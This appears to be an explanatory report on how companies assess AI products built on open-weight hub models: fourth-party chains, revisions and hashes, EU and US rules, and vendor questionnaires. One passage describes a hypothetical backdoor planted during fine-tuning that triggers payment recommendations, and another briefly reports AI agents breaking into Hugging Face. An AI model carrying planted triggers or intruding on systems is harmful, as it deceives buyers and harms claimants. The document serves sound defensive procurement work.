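# How buyers assess AI products built on models from public hubs: supplier chains, questions and evidence

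## How a model from a public hub ends up inside a purchased product

Many sellers build their AI products around a model they did not make, which they downloaded from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models. Hugging Face runs the largest hub and says more than 50,000 organisations use it. The download is mainly the model's weights, the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if nothing else about it is public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

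A company that buys such a product signs a contract with the vendor, but it usually has none with the laboratory that trained the model, the people who later altered it, or the hub. Risk managers call a supplier's supplier a fourth party, and the term can also cover everyone further up the chain.

### From the producer to the buyer

Tarn Mutual, an invented insurer, buys a claims assistant from Clerkwell, an invented software company. Tarn's staff upload a claim file, and the assistant summarises it and proposes a next step.

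The model behind the product began at Calder Lab, which trained Calder-30B, a base model with 30 billion weights, and published it under a licence that permits commercial use. Someone with the hub account fen-tunes downloaded Calder-30B and fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a much smaller collection of text. They used tens of thousands of insurance letters and claim summaries, and trained until the weights had shifted enough for the model to write like a claims handler. They then published the result as Calder-30B-Claims. They didn't need Calder Lab's approval and didn't have to tell the lab.

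Calder-30B-Claims is expensive to run because its 30 billion weights, at 16 bits each, fill 60 gigabytes, more than many graphics processors can hold. The owner of another account, smallbits, therefore made a quantised copy. A program divided the weights into small blocks, stored a scale for each block, and rounded every weight to one of sixteen levels on that scale. Sixteen levels need only 4 bits, so the file shrank to a little over 15 gigabytes. The rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, which sometimes changes the model's answers.

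In practice, quantised copies mostly come from outsiders too. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the hub's own mid-year figures, reports 28,531 conversions of models in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to GGUF, a file format common for quantised models. The Qwen team had published 54 of them. Such copies can also get more downloads than the original. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 117,000 downloads for a new model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and 1.38 million for a GGUF version from another account.

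Clerkwell chose the smallbits copy because it was cheap to run and did well in a trial. Clerkwell owns no graphics processors, so it rents from Oxbow Compute. Oxbow is an inference host, a company that keeps models loaded on its own machines and returns answers over the internet. (Hugging Face advertises access to more than 45,000 models through such hosts.) Clerkwell told Oxbow which model to load, and Oxbow fetched the files from the hub. Clerkwell then wrote standing instructions for the model, connected it to a search over policy documents, added a user interface and sold the result as its own product.

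Each party along the way had its hands on something different:

| Party | What it can change | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Calder Lab (producer) | The base model, before release and in later versions | Its own training data; little of what others build on the model |
| fen-tunes (fine-tuner) | Any weight in its version | Calder's weights and its own insurance letters, but not Calder's data |
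| smallbits (quantiser) | Any weight again, and the file format | The files from fen-tunes, but neither set of training data |
| Hugging Face (hub) | The stored files, and who may fetch them | Every file and its history on the hub, but not how a publisher made it |
| Oxbow Compute (inference host) | The copy it loads, its precision and the software that runs it | The files, the claims text that passes through, and the answers |
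| Clerkwell (vendor) | The choice of model and host, the instructions, the connected documents | The hub page, the files if it downloads them, and its own test results, but not the inside of Oxbow's machines |
| Tarn Mutual (buyer) | How its staff use the product | The answers on the screen, and whatever Clerkwell discloses |

In this chain, Tarn has a contract only with Clerkwell. Clerkwell has a contract with Oxbow, and it accepted Hugging Face's terms of service if it opened an account there. Clerkwell's only legal tie to Calder Lab, fen-tunes and smallbits is the licence attached to each model, which sets out what a user may do and rarely obliges the publisher to do anything. The people behind fen-tunes and smallbits may be hobbyists whose real names nobody in the chain knows. To learn anything from them, Tarn has to ask Clerkwell, which may have no better source than the hub page.

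Supply chains like this exist, and some carry known faults. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. One was a small text sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads. Its file format allows hidden code to run when a program loads the model. The researchers found 24 models fine-tuned from the classifier, some of which had inherited the format, and 82 applications on the hub that used the classifier. Its name also appeared 594 times in the code of 449 public software projects, five of which shipped it inside ready-made production packages. A customer of any of those projects would have been in Tarn's position.

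A supply chain also gets longer when a developer builds on a converted copy of a model instead of the producer's original, because the converter becomes another fourth party for the buyer. Many developers use such copies. According to the hub's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune copies of other people's models.

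### What a repository on the hub contains

A model on the hub is stored in a repository, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder. Each time the publisher saves a change, the system records the folder's new state, called a revision, under a unique identifier. Anyone with the identifier can request that exact revision for as long as the repository stays up.

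The weights take up nearly all the space in the folder. The folder also contains configuration files, which specify the model's internal dimensions and how a program should assemble it, and tokenizer files, which set how the program cuts text into the pieces that the model processes. Some publishers add their own code for models that the standard software cannot run without it. Code in a repository deserves a security reviewer's attention because it could be malicious, and some older weight formats can also contain code.

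A visitor to a model's page first sees the model card, the publisher's own description of the model. The page for Ergo, a 598-billion-weight model from Amazon, is fairly typical. It has separate tabs for the card, the files and their versions, and public discussion. A row of tags above the tabs lists the task (text generation), the language, the numerical precision and the licence, which Amazon wrote for this model. A few lines of sample code further down the page load the model by name.

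Publishers fill in the card and the tags themselves, including the base-model tag, which names the model that the new one came from. Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to reconstruct fine-tuning chains, and there is hardly any other way to study thousands of models. But the tag is a statement by an interested party. If smallbits had left it blank, or entered Calder-30B instead of Calder-30B-Claims, the fine-tuning step would have been missing from the recorded lineage, and Clerkwell would have had no reason to ask about fen-tunes.

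Many publishers don't write a model card. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found a card in 66.4 per cent of the 3,030,698 public model repositories created by 2 September 2026. They checked only that the card file existed, so the share with a useful card must be lower. They also cite earlier work in which only 37.8 per cent of models declared a licence in machine-readable form.

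The total of three million repositories is still growing. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026. A July snapshot in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) held 2,942,466, and the hub's own counter showed 3,192,960 in late October. The net gain from February to October was more than 2,000 repositories a day, far more than any staff could examine by hand. According to the AI Wire's summary, 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. If a vendor picks a famous model, many others have at least used it, whereas a niche fine-tune like Calder-30B-Claims may have had a few dozen users, none of whom examined it closely.

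The hub is also a supplier, with its own history and owner. Stan (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face CEO* that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. In August of that year, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* that the chip maker NVIDIA was buying the company for $12.9 billion. NVIDIA is also one of the two companies that published the most new models on the hub in 2026, so the purchase would give one company both the hub and a good part of the models on it.

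### The ordinary vendor review

Large organisations already have a routine for checking suppliers, and they apply it to a claims assistant as they would to any other software. Tarn's risk team first assigns the purchase to a risk tier. Claim files contain medical and financial details, so the tier is high, which means more questions and approval from someone more senior. Clerkwell then fills in a questionnaire on encryption, staff access, backups and similar topics. It attaches certificates and audit reports, typically a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes and tests a service company's controls. Lawyers negotiate contract terms on liability, notice of security breaches and perhaps a right to audit. Tarn then repeats a shorter version of the check, often once a year.

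The routine works tolerably well for catching problems such as a vendor's careless password habits, but it was not designed to find a model. PwC's *Responsible AI and third-party risk management*, a consultancy's guide, warns that SOC 2 reports and general questionnaires often lack the detail to show how a vendor uses AI, what data the AI relies on, or whether adequate controls exist. Some buyers do not know which of their vendors use AI, and PwC describes companies that search network records for ".ai" addresses to find out. In *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, an opinion piece for privacy professionals, Gözüküçük-Ugurlu partly blames procurement teams' habit of relying on updated contract language and existing relationships with big players while paying less attention to the dependencies behind the vendor. PwC sells advice on this problem and Gözüküçük-Ugurlu offers no figures,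 so neither shows how common the gap is. Every document in Tarn's file describes Clerkwell itself, so Clerkwell could pass the whole review while running a model whose last two authors are known only by pseudonyms, unless one of the newer rules or question lists that reach past the vendor prompts somebody to ask.

### Origin, integrity, behaviour and change

The question "Is the model safe?" is too vague to ask Clerkwell, because it combines at least four issues, and evidence that settles one can be useless for another.

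A model's origin covers who made it, what they made it from, and who handled it along the way. Tarn may care about origin because of the licence, the training data, or a rule from its regulator or its own policy that restricts suppliers from certain countries. Neither the vendor's nationality nor the last publisher's is enough to establish it. According to the AI Wire, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights) in the first part of 2026 were built on Chinese models. A vendor can therefore truthfully say "we use an American model" without mentioning that it was built on a Chinese one. Even with a complete list of names, the buyer would not know what data the base model was trained on for most releases, if Mozilla's sixteen are typical.

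A file has integrity if nobody has altered it since its maker released it, so integrity always refers to one particular release. If Oxbow's file matches the one smallbits published bit for bit, then nobody tampered with it on the hub, on the way to Oxbow or on Oxbow's disks. The match would not show that smallbits quantised the model honestly. Clerkwell can't check that by comparing the file with Calder Lab's original either, because fine-tuning and quantisation both change the numbers throughout, and the two files would differ even if everyone had behaved properly.

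Tarn is paying for the model's behaviour, meaning what it does with real claims. That behaviour depends on Clerkwell's instructions and documents as well as on the weights. Ordinary tests can measure how often the summaries are right, but they are much less reliable at detecting a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Suppose fen-tunes had trained the model to recommend payment whenever an invoice contains a certain odd phrase. Tarn could test the model on thousands of past claims without any of them containing the phrase. The integrity check would still pass, because a bit-for-bit copy includes the backdoor. People alter the behaviour of hub models on a large scale, mostly openly. The October trending list included a reworked Qwen model with "Uncensored" in its name and 1.73 million downloads. If a publisher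 chose not to disclose an alteration, its derivative would look the same in that list as an honest one.

Finally, the model that Tarn tested in March may not be the one that answers in September, because several parties can replace it without telling Tarn. Clerkwell may switch to a newer or cheaper model. Oxbow may load a copy at lower precision to save memory. smallbits may upload new files under the old name. The sample code on the Ergo page gives the model's name but no revision, so it fetches whatever files are currently in the repository. If Oxbow's software does the same, a restart can change the model Tarn is using.

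Repositories can also become unavailable. During the roughly three weeks that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues spent collecting data, owners deleted, made private or restricted access to 2.2 per cent of the models, some 66,000 repositories, so the researchers could not retrieve any record of changes for them. A vendor that keeps its own copy of a fixed revision is protected if the publisher unexpectedly replaces the model or removes it. But the vendor also stops receiving the publisher's corrections, so someone at Clerkwell has to watch for them and decide when to switch to a newer revision. Each switch puts into service a model that Tarn's original tests didn't cover.

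## What rules and review procedures ask about a supplier's suppliers

Regulators in finance and health care expect a firm to examine its vendor's suppliers as well as the vendor. They wrote their rules mainly for subcontractors, companies that run part of a service or handle the customer's data. Oxbow Compute fits that description because it runs the model and sees the claim files. Calder Lab, fen-tunes and smallbits fit it poorly because they published files, receive no claims data, and may not know that Clerkwell exists. Rules based on who runs the service or handles the data therefore cover Oxbow but tend not to cover the other three.

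The rules that bind Tarn Mutual depend on where it does business. An insurer in the European Union has to follow EU law on technology suppliers. American bank guidance doesn't cover insurers, and the American health-sector guide is voluntary, but Tarn can borrow from both.

### American bank guidance

*Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued in June 2023, has the widest definition of a subcontractor. The definition, in a footnote, covers any "suppliers, service providers, or other organizations" whose help a vendor enlists. A bank could read that to include Calder Lab, although "enlist" suggests that the vendor asked for the help, which Clerkwell did not do.

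The guidance advises a bank to find out how much of the work its vendor passes on, how the vendor chooses and oversees its subcontractors, where they are, and whether several activities depend on the same one. The bank should also review how the vendor keeps its inventory of technology and contractors up to date. The guidance also covers the vendor's legally binding arrangements with other parties. A model licence is one of these, so a bank has a reason to ask for the licence of every model in the chain, even if it decides that the publishers aren't subcontractors.

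The regulators also cover cases where a vendor can't or won't supply information. The bank should record the gap, assess the resulting risk, and then look for other information, add controls or monitoring, or consider a different vendor. This is probably the most useful part of the document for a model from a hub, because the bank may never learn who runs the fen-tunes account. A reviewer can write "unknown" as long as someone then decides what to do about it.

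The guidance does not have the force of law, but bank examiners review how a bank manages its vendors and consider what they find when they rate the bank. The guidance may soon change. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the agencies proposed a replacement on 11 September 2026 to "move away from overly broad, process-driven approaches". Banks would still be liable for what their vendors do when performing regulated banking activities. The agencies later extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and they will rescind the 2023 guidance only when the replacement is final.

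American banks have separate guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on a faulty calculation or prediction. The OCC (2026), one of the three regulators, issued an updated version in April. It covers models bought from vendors but not generative AI, so a bank that wanted to buy Clerkwell's assistant would have to base its questions on the third-party guidance.

### The EU's rules for financial firms

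The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets out the detailed rules on subcontracting, which apply when a subcontracted information technology service supports a "critical or important" function. An insurer would find it hard to argue that claims handling is not such a function. Tarn could still argue that the assistant doesn't support that function if its staff could go back to reading the files themselves the same afternoon.

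If the rules apply, Tarn must decide before it signs whether Clerkwell may subcontract. It may sign only after finding that ten conditions hold. Among them, Clerkwell must be able to identify all relevant subcontractors and give Tarn the information it needs to assess them. Each subcontractor must grant Tarn and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection as Clerkwell does. Tarn must have staff who can monitor the risks, and it must have assessed where the subcontractors are and what would happen if one failed. After signing, Clerkwell must tell Tarn in good time about any material change to its subcontracting, and it can make the change only once Tarn has approved it or let the notice period pass without objecting. If Clerkwell makes the change over an objection, the contract can let Tarn terminate.

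All of this applies to Oxbow. Under the preamble, firms should concentrate on subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, including those whose disruption would impair its security or continuity, and the assistant stops if Oxbow's machines stop. But if the smallbits account disappeared, Oxbow would still have its copy and Tarn's staff would notice no change. The natural reading therefore excludes smallbits, because it provides no continuing service.

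A strict supervisor might reply that a sabotaged file impairs the security of the service no matter who published it. That reading would be hard to comply with, because smallbits would then have to grant Tarn inspection rights, which an anonymous account holder is unlikely to do. The workable solution is for Clerkwell to treat the weights as part of its own product and take responsibility for them.

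The notice rule has a similar gap. If Clerkwell replaced the smallbits copy with a different model but kept Oxbow as its host, the subcontractors would stay the same, so Tarn could lose the model it had tested without any "material change" to the subcontracting. Tarn has to ask for notice of model changes separately.

An earlier draft went further, with an article on monitoring the subcontracting chain. The Commission rejected that draft in January 2025 because the article exceeded the Commission's mandate, according to *RTS (EU) 2025/532*, a DORA reference page by the company Bauer Group. Bird & Bird's *Final RTS on Subcontracting under DORA has been published* reports that the European supervisory authorities proposed no further amendments of their own. The final preamble still calls it essential to identify the overall chain when it may be long or complex, but a preamble only helps to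 interpret the articles.

### Voluntary guides that mention models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published AI 600-1, its voluntary profile for managing the risks of generative AI, in July 2024. Section GOVERN 6.1, on policies for third-party risks, suggests that a buyer extend its vendor assessments to products with generative AI embedded in them, take account of fine-tuned models, and check vendors and open-source tools against databases of incidents and vulnerabilities. GOVERN 6.2, on contingency plans for when a third party's data or AI system fails, recommends keeping redundant copies, including copies of model weights. Tarn or Clerkwell could do all of this for a model from a hub without a contract with anyone upstream. However, the actions are only a line or two each, and the buyer has to turn them into questions.

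The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a coalition of American hospitals, insurers and device makers, is much more detailed. It covers a purchase from the first idea to the end of the contract. The buyer first rates the product by the harm it could do. AI that supports a decision while people review every output is medium impact, and AI that substantially influences important decisions is high impact. The guide's examples of high impact include fraud detection that automatically denies claims. Tarn's assistant would start as medium because staff read its proposals, and would move to high if staff came to accept those proposals by default.

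The guide then tells the buyer to look at the vendor's use of third-party models, inventory of open-source components, tracking of model versions and lineage (the earlier models from which a model was derived), and process for monitoring its own suppliers. It also recommends a machine-readable list of the models and services in the product, or equivalent documentation. The contract should give the buyer an inventory of all third-party AI services and models, notice when those relationships change, and the right to reject particular subcontractors. The vendor should impose the buyer's security and privacy terms on its subcontractors.

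Those terms again depend on the vendor having someone to impose them on. The strictest, in the sample agreement on health data, cover subcontractors that "create, receive, maintain, or transmit" patient information. In Tarn's chain, that subcontractor is Oxbow. The model's three publishers never handle the data, so Clerkwell could comply in full without knowing anything about those publishers.

### The EU AI Act

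The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places some duties directly on the makers of models. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a component for it, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Publishers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model Calder-30B. Clerkwell might therefore formally need an agreement with Calder Lab, which has never negotiated with anyone who downloads its weights.

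Article 25 probably doesn't help Tarn, because it applies only to high-risk systems. For insurance, the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing of life and health policies, and Tarn's assistant does neither. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for systems on that list. Anyone who relies on Article 25 in a contract should check the consolidated text on the day of signing.

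Article 53 applies to makers of general-purpose models, whatever the product. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities. They must also give companies that build the model into their own systems documents describing its design, intended tasks, inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Makers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Makers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

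A maker who releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to produce either set of documents if the weights and information on the model's architecture and use are public. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, so one that bars commercial use does not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

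People who modify a model can become its provider in law. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Suppose that Calder Lab trained its 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token:

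6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 6 × 10²³. If fen-tunes ran three times through 50 million tokens of insurance letters, the same formula gives 2.7 × 10¹⁹, about 22,000 times too little. Quantisation takes even less compute.

| Who released the model | Documents owed to a company that builds on it | Public summary of training content |
|---|---|---|
| Calder Lab, if the model were closed | Yes | Yes |
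| Calder Lab, under an open-source licence | No | Yes |
| A lab whose open model has systemic risk | Yes | Yes |
| fen-tunes or smallbits, far below the threshold | No | No |

The open-source exemption leaves Clerkwell without documents that the maker of a closed model would owe it. Clerkwell can still read the architecture from the files, and the summary of training content is public either way, so it mainly loses the fuller account of where the training data came from and how the lab selected it. The exemption affects Tarn less directly, since even the maker of a closed model owes these documents to Clerkwell and not to Clerkwell's customers. The last row shows a bigger gap. The two parties who changed the weights last, and about whom Tarn knows least, owe nobody anything, and that would be true even without the exemption.

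### Limits on models by country of origin

A few American rules exclude models because of who made them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Department of Defense to keep AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems and restricts what defence contractors may use in their work for the department. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, released a draft contract clause that would require American AI systems.

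Neither concerns a private insurer that sells nothing to the government, but both raise a problem that Tarn would face if it wrote a similar rule. A ban on AI "developed by" a company clearly covers that company's own releases. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that an American firm fine-tuned from one of those releases. The American firm did develop something, yet nearly everything the model can do came from the original weights. A contractor who wants to be safe will treat the fine-tuned model as covered. The question comes up in practice because some American open releases are built on Chinese models.

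Tarn can avoid the argument by writing its policy to exclude any model with a listed developer anywhere in its lineage. It should also say what it is worried about. A model running on Oxbow's machines doesn't send data to its original developer just because that developer trained it. If Tarn is worried about where its claim files go, it should ask about the host. The developer's nationality matters more if Tarn is worried about planted behaviour, slanted answers or future sanctions.

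### What the standard questionnaires leave out

Most buyers send a standard form instead of writing their own questions. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide contains one of the longer forms, with 69 questions specific to AI. In question 51, the buyer asks whether the vendor uses "any third-party models, APIs, or data services" and asks it to identify them all. The next six questions cover how the vendor checks and monitors those suppliers. Others cover the origin of training data, version control, and model cards or similar documents.

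Clerkwell could answer question 51 with "Yes, we use a leading open-weight language model, hosted by Oxbow Compute". That is true, and a busy reviewer might accept it. The 69 questions include no request for a repository, revision or hash. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.

Question 24 of the form names Hugging Face, along with ChatGPT, as an example of a shared online service that might process the buyer's data. Clerkwell could truthfully say that it doesn't use Hugging Face that way, since the hub only supplied the files. But a reviewer who saw "no" next to the name might conclude that nothing in the product came from the hub.

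The Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask*, a list for public bodies that buy AI, has no question about base models or hubs. Most of its questions are for the buyer's own team to discuss. The closest ones cover how to assess and audit third-party AI providers, how open-source and proprietary models compare on cost and support, and how to track versions of prompts and model configurations. The list says that it suits custom-built systems best, and that for a ready-made product like Clerkwell's, procurement staff are likely to concentrate on licensing and access.

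Vendors may instead offer a form they have already completed, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI-CAIQ, Shared Assessments' SIG or the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. A reviewer can quickly check whether the form covers the model's origin by searching the answers for a repository name and a revision. If neither is there, the form may still be good evidence about passwords and backups, but Tarn has to ask about the model separately.

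### Twenty questions for the vendor

It helps to ask for something that exists, such as an identifier, a date, a file or a name, because a vague reply is then clearly not an answer. The supplier should also be able to answer "we don't know". Tarn should say in its covering letter that an honest gap won't by itself lose Clerkwell the sale, because otherwise Clerkwell will guess. Questions 1, 2, 7 and 16 may be enough for a low-risk product, but Tarn's assistant reads medical details, so Tarn sends Clerkwell all twenty.

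The first six concern origin.

| | Question | A reply that evades it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every model that processes our data, which hub, repository and revision did the files come from? | "A leading open model." |
| 2 | Which model was each one made from, and so on back to one trained from scratch? How do you know? | "It belongs to the Calder family." |
| 3 | Which person, company or account published each model in that line, and what do you know about them beyond the account name? | "A trusted community contributor." |
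| 4 | Which licence applied to each model when you downloaded it, and can you send the copies you kept? | "All our components permit commercial use." |
| 5 | For which steps in the line do you have a description of the training data, and for which do you have none? | "The model was trained on diverse, high-quality data." |
| 6 | Did any developer on the attached list make any model in the line, even if you got the files from someone else? | "We use an American model." |

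Clerkwell can answer question 1 in a minute if it kept a record of the revision identifier, which on Hugging Face is a string of 40 letters and digits. The second half of question 2 matters as much as the first, because Clerkwell's knowledge of the lineage may come entirely from a tag that smallbits typed in. Clerkwell would have to answer "nothing" to question 3 for two of the three publishers. It can say in answer to question 5 that fen-tunes used insurance letters, if the model card mentions them. Tarn would then want to know whose letters they were and whether the policyholders' names had been removed, and Clerkwell probably can't find out.

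Integrity takes the next five questions.

| | Question | A reply that evades it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | What is the SHA-256 hash (a standard type) of each weight file now in production, and who computed it, when and on which machine? | "We verify all files." |
| 8 | Does each hash match the publisher's file at the revision in your answer to question 1? | "Hugging Face is a secure platform." |
| 9 | In what format are the weights, and does loading them run any code from the repository? | "We follow industry best practice." |
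| 10 | Which scanner checked the files, in which version, on what date and with what result? | "The hub scans everything." |
| 11 | Who can replace the files between the download and the running service, including at your host, and how would you notice? | "Access is strictly controlled." |

Clerkwell will probably have to ask its host, Oxbow, for the answer to question 7. Oxbow downloaded the files directly from the hub, so Clerkwell may never have had a copy. If Clerkwell downloaded the file today and computed a hash, the hash would describe the hub's file, not the one on Oxbow's machines, which is why the question mentions the machine. If Oxbow refuses to supply the value, Tarn will know that Clerkwell can't tell which file produces the answers Tarn's staff receive.

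Questions 12 to 15 are about behaviour.

| | Question | A reply that evades it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Which tests did you run on this exact revision, at the precision your host uses and with your own instructions in place? Please send the results. | A link to the base model's benchmark scores. |
| 13 | How did the quantised copy's answers differ from those of the model it was made from? | "There is no noticeable loss of quality." |
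| 14 | What did you do to look for behaviour that someone might have planted in the model, and what could your method have missed? | "The model passed our safety checks." |
| 15 | Which instructions, documents and filters affect the answers besides the model, and who can change them? | "Our proprietary AI layer." |

A vendor may well answer question 12 with Calder Lab's published scores, which are easy to find and usually good, but those scores are for a model two steps earlier in the chain. Tarn can instead offer a few hundred closed claims, with the names removed, and ask Clerkwell to run them through the production system. On question 14, "nothing" is a more useful answer than a general assurance, because Tarn can then decide whether to pay for a test or limit what the assistant is allowed to do.

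The last five cover change.

| | Question | A reply that evades it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Does your software, or your host's, request a fixed revision or whatever files are current? Please send the line of configuration. | "We always use a stable version." |
| 17 | How many days before you change the model, its precision or its host will you tell us? | "We'll inform you of significant updates." |
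| 18 | Which models have answered customers' requests in the past twelve months, and between which dates? | "We continuously improve our models." |
| 19 | Who watches the repositories in the line for corrections and security warnings, and when did they last look? | "Our team monitors the AI landscape." |
| 20 | If you had to withdraw this model tomorrow, what would you run instead, and how soon? | "Our architecture is model-agnostic." |

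Question 17 names the model, the precision and the host separately because a promise to announce "significant" changes would let Clerkwell decide what is significant. The health-sector guide suggests 30 days' notice for ordinary updates and 72 hours for security patches, which would be a reasonable opening request. Question 18 is a check on question 17, since a vendor that changed models four times last year without telling anyone will probably do it again. Tarn should compare the replies to questions 16 and 1. If the configuration line contains no revision, the identifier Clerkwell gave may already be out of date.

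## Vendors' written answers and the contract terms behind them

Even if Clerkwell gives specific answers to all twenty questions, Tarn Mutual has only Clerkwell's word that they are true. How much Tarn Mutual can rely on them depends partly on what Clerkwell knows about its own model and partly on the consequences Clerkwell would face for a wrong answer.

### What vendors wrote on one widely used form

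*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of such answers. It examines responses to a form of 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI to the public sector. The GovAI Coalition, which American state and local agencies set up in 2023, publishes the form, and more than 300 public bodies use it. The study analyses the 39 completed forms that the coalition had received by October 2025 and draws on interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

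Two of the researchers scored the forms with a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. A vendor gets 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for general information from which a buyer could draw some inferences, and 3 for specifics. The researchers applied the rubric to four topics: intended use and its limits, governance, training data, and evaluation. For each topic, they first picked the questions most likely to bring out the information, so that a vendor wouldn't lose marks for omitting it elsewhere. They then scored the answers separately, discussed their differences, and agreed on a final score. They report high initial agreement but give no statistic for it.

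Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. On training data, 22 scored 1, ten scored 2 and only seven scored 3. One low-scoring vendor wrote that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Another cited "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which would fit almost any language model. A vendor of permit-review software did somewhat better by mentioning historical project files from municipal permitting departments, but didn't name the municipalities.

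Twenty-one of the 39 vendors reported no performance results (the paper also gives 22 as the number with the lowest evaluation score). Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a metric, such as accuracy, without giving a number for it. No vendor scored 3. One that scored 2 reported 79.5 per cent precision for an office chatbot, against a target of 90, and didn't explain how it measured this. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so an agency could not have repeated the vendors' tests.

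The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed. The researchers didn't check the answers against the products, so a vendor that invented a detailed training history could have scored 3.

Some of the vagueness about models comes from the form itself. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* requests only a "general description of the model(s) used" and offers "built on an existing open source model" as an example. Clerkwell could repeat that example as its answer without naming Calder-30B. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has a more direct yes-or-no question: does the product use foundation models (large general-purpose models) or third-party AI components? A yes leads to an inventory.

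### Why the answers were thin

The coalition puts completed forms in a public, searchable registry, and some vendors treated the form as advertising. One told the researchers it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. In the space for performance metrics, a vendor reported a 70 to 90 per cent cut in report-writing time. That may interest a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

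Vendors also worried that competitors could obtain their answers through public-records requests. One said of its methods, "that's our edge". Giving precise answers was therefore a commercial risk, and vendors apparently faced no penalty for being vague.

Many vendors didn't have the information because they had built on or fine-tuned somebody else's model. They often couldn't find out what data it was trained on, what licensing arrangements lay behind it, or how it worked inside. Some used the form to limit their responsibility by writing that performance depended on the customer's data, prompts or setting. Others described themselves as integrators rather than creators. When Kuehnert and colleagues coded the answers, one of their labels was "displacement of responsibility due to reliance on third parties", but they don't report how many forms received that label.

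Several interviewees suggested adding a menu of common foundation models, since "everyone is using GPT". That would save time for products built on a well-known model. But if Clerkwell picked "Calder" from a menu, its answer would leave out the two later publishers, fen-tunes and smallbits. Clerkwell is also worse off in one respect than a vendor that rents a closed model. That vendor has a contract under which it can at least ask the model's maker, which knows the training data. Clerkwell has no such contract with fen-tunes.

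In the researchers' interviews, vendors and agencies often described the form as the start of a working relationship. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave an honest, imperfect answer because it knew the request "wasn't a 'gotcha'". Even a poor answer can help. When a vendor wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case", an agency could reply by describing its own use case. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and they want agencies to combine the forms with independent audits, pilots or tests.

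This defence of the forms is convincing when the vendor knows the answer or can look it up. A second conversation might well get Clerkwell to find its model's revision identifier, but it won't reveal whose insurance letters fen-tunes used, because neither Clerkwell nor the buyer knows.

### How far this applies to companies

Tarn has some advantages over a city. It isn't subject to public-records laws and can sign a confidentiality agreement, so Clerkwell has less reason to fear that a competitor will read its answers. Tarn can also refuse to buy until the answers are complete. But neither advantage gives Clerkwell information it never had, so private buyers should face almost the same supply-chain problem as cities.

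The study's sample was also unusual, because all the interviewees came from organisations involved with a coalition that promotes disclosure, and eight of the nine vendor employees worked at firms of 50 people or fewer. Vendors with no interest in such a coalition may well disclose less. Large software companies could disclose more, because they have more staff to find the answers, or less, because they have more lawyers who might remove answers before they are sent.

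Surveys of private buyers suggest that many would not notice an answer that lacked detail. Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026) covers 1,465 people in IT or IT security and concerns suppliers in general, not AI. Only 42 per cent said their organisation assesses its suppliers' suppliers, including 19 per cent who said it does so only for critical suppliers. On average, 27 per cent of vendors never answered a questionnaire. Sixty per cent said they wait four months or longer for a reply, by which time a vendor like Clerkwell could have changed models.

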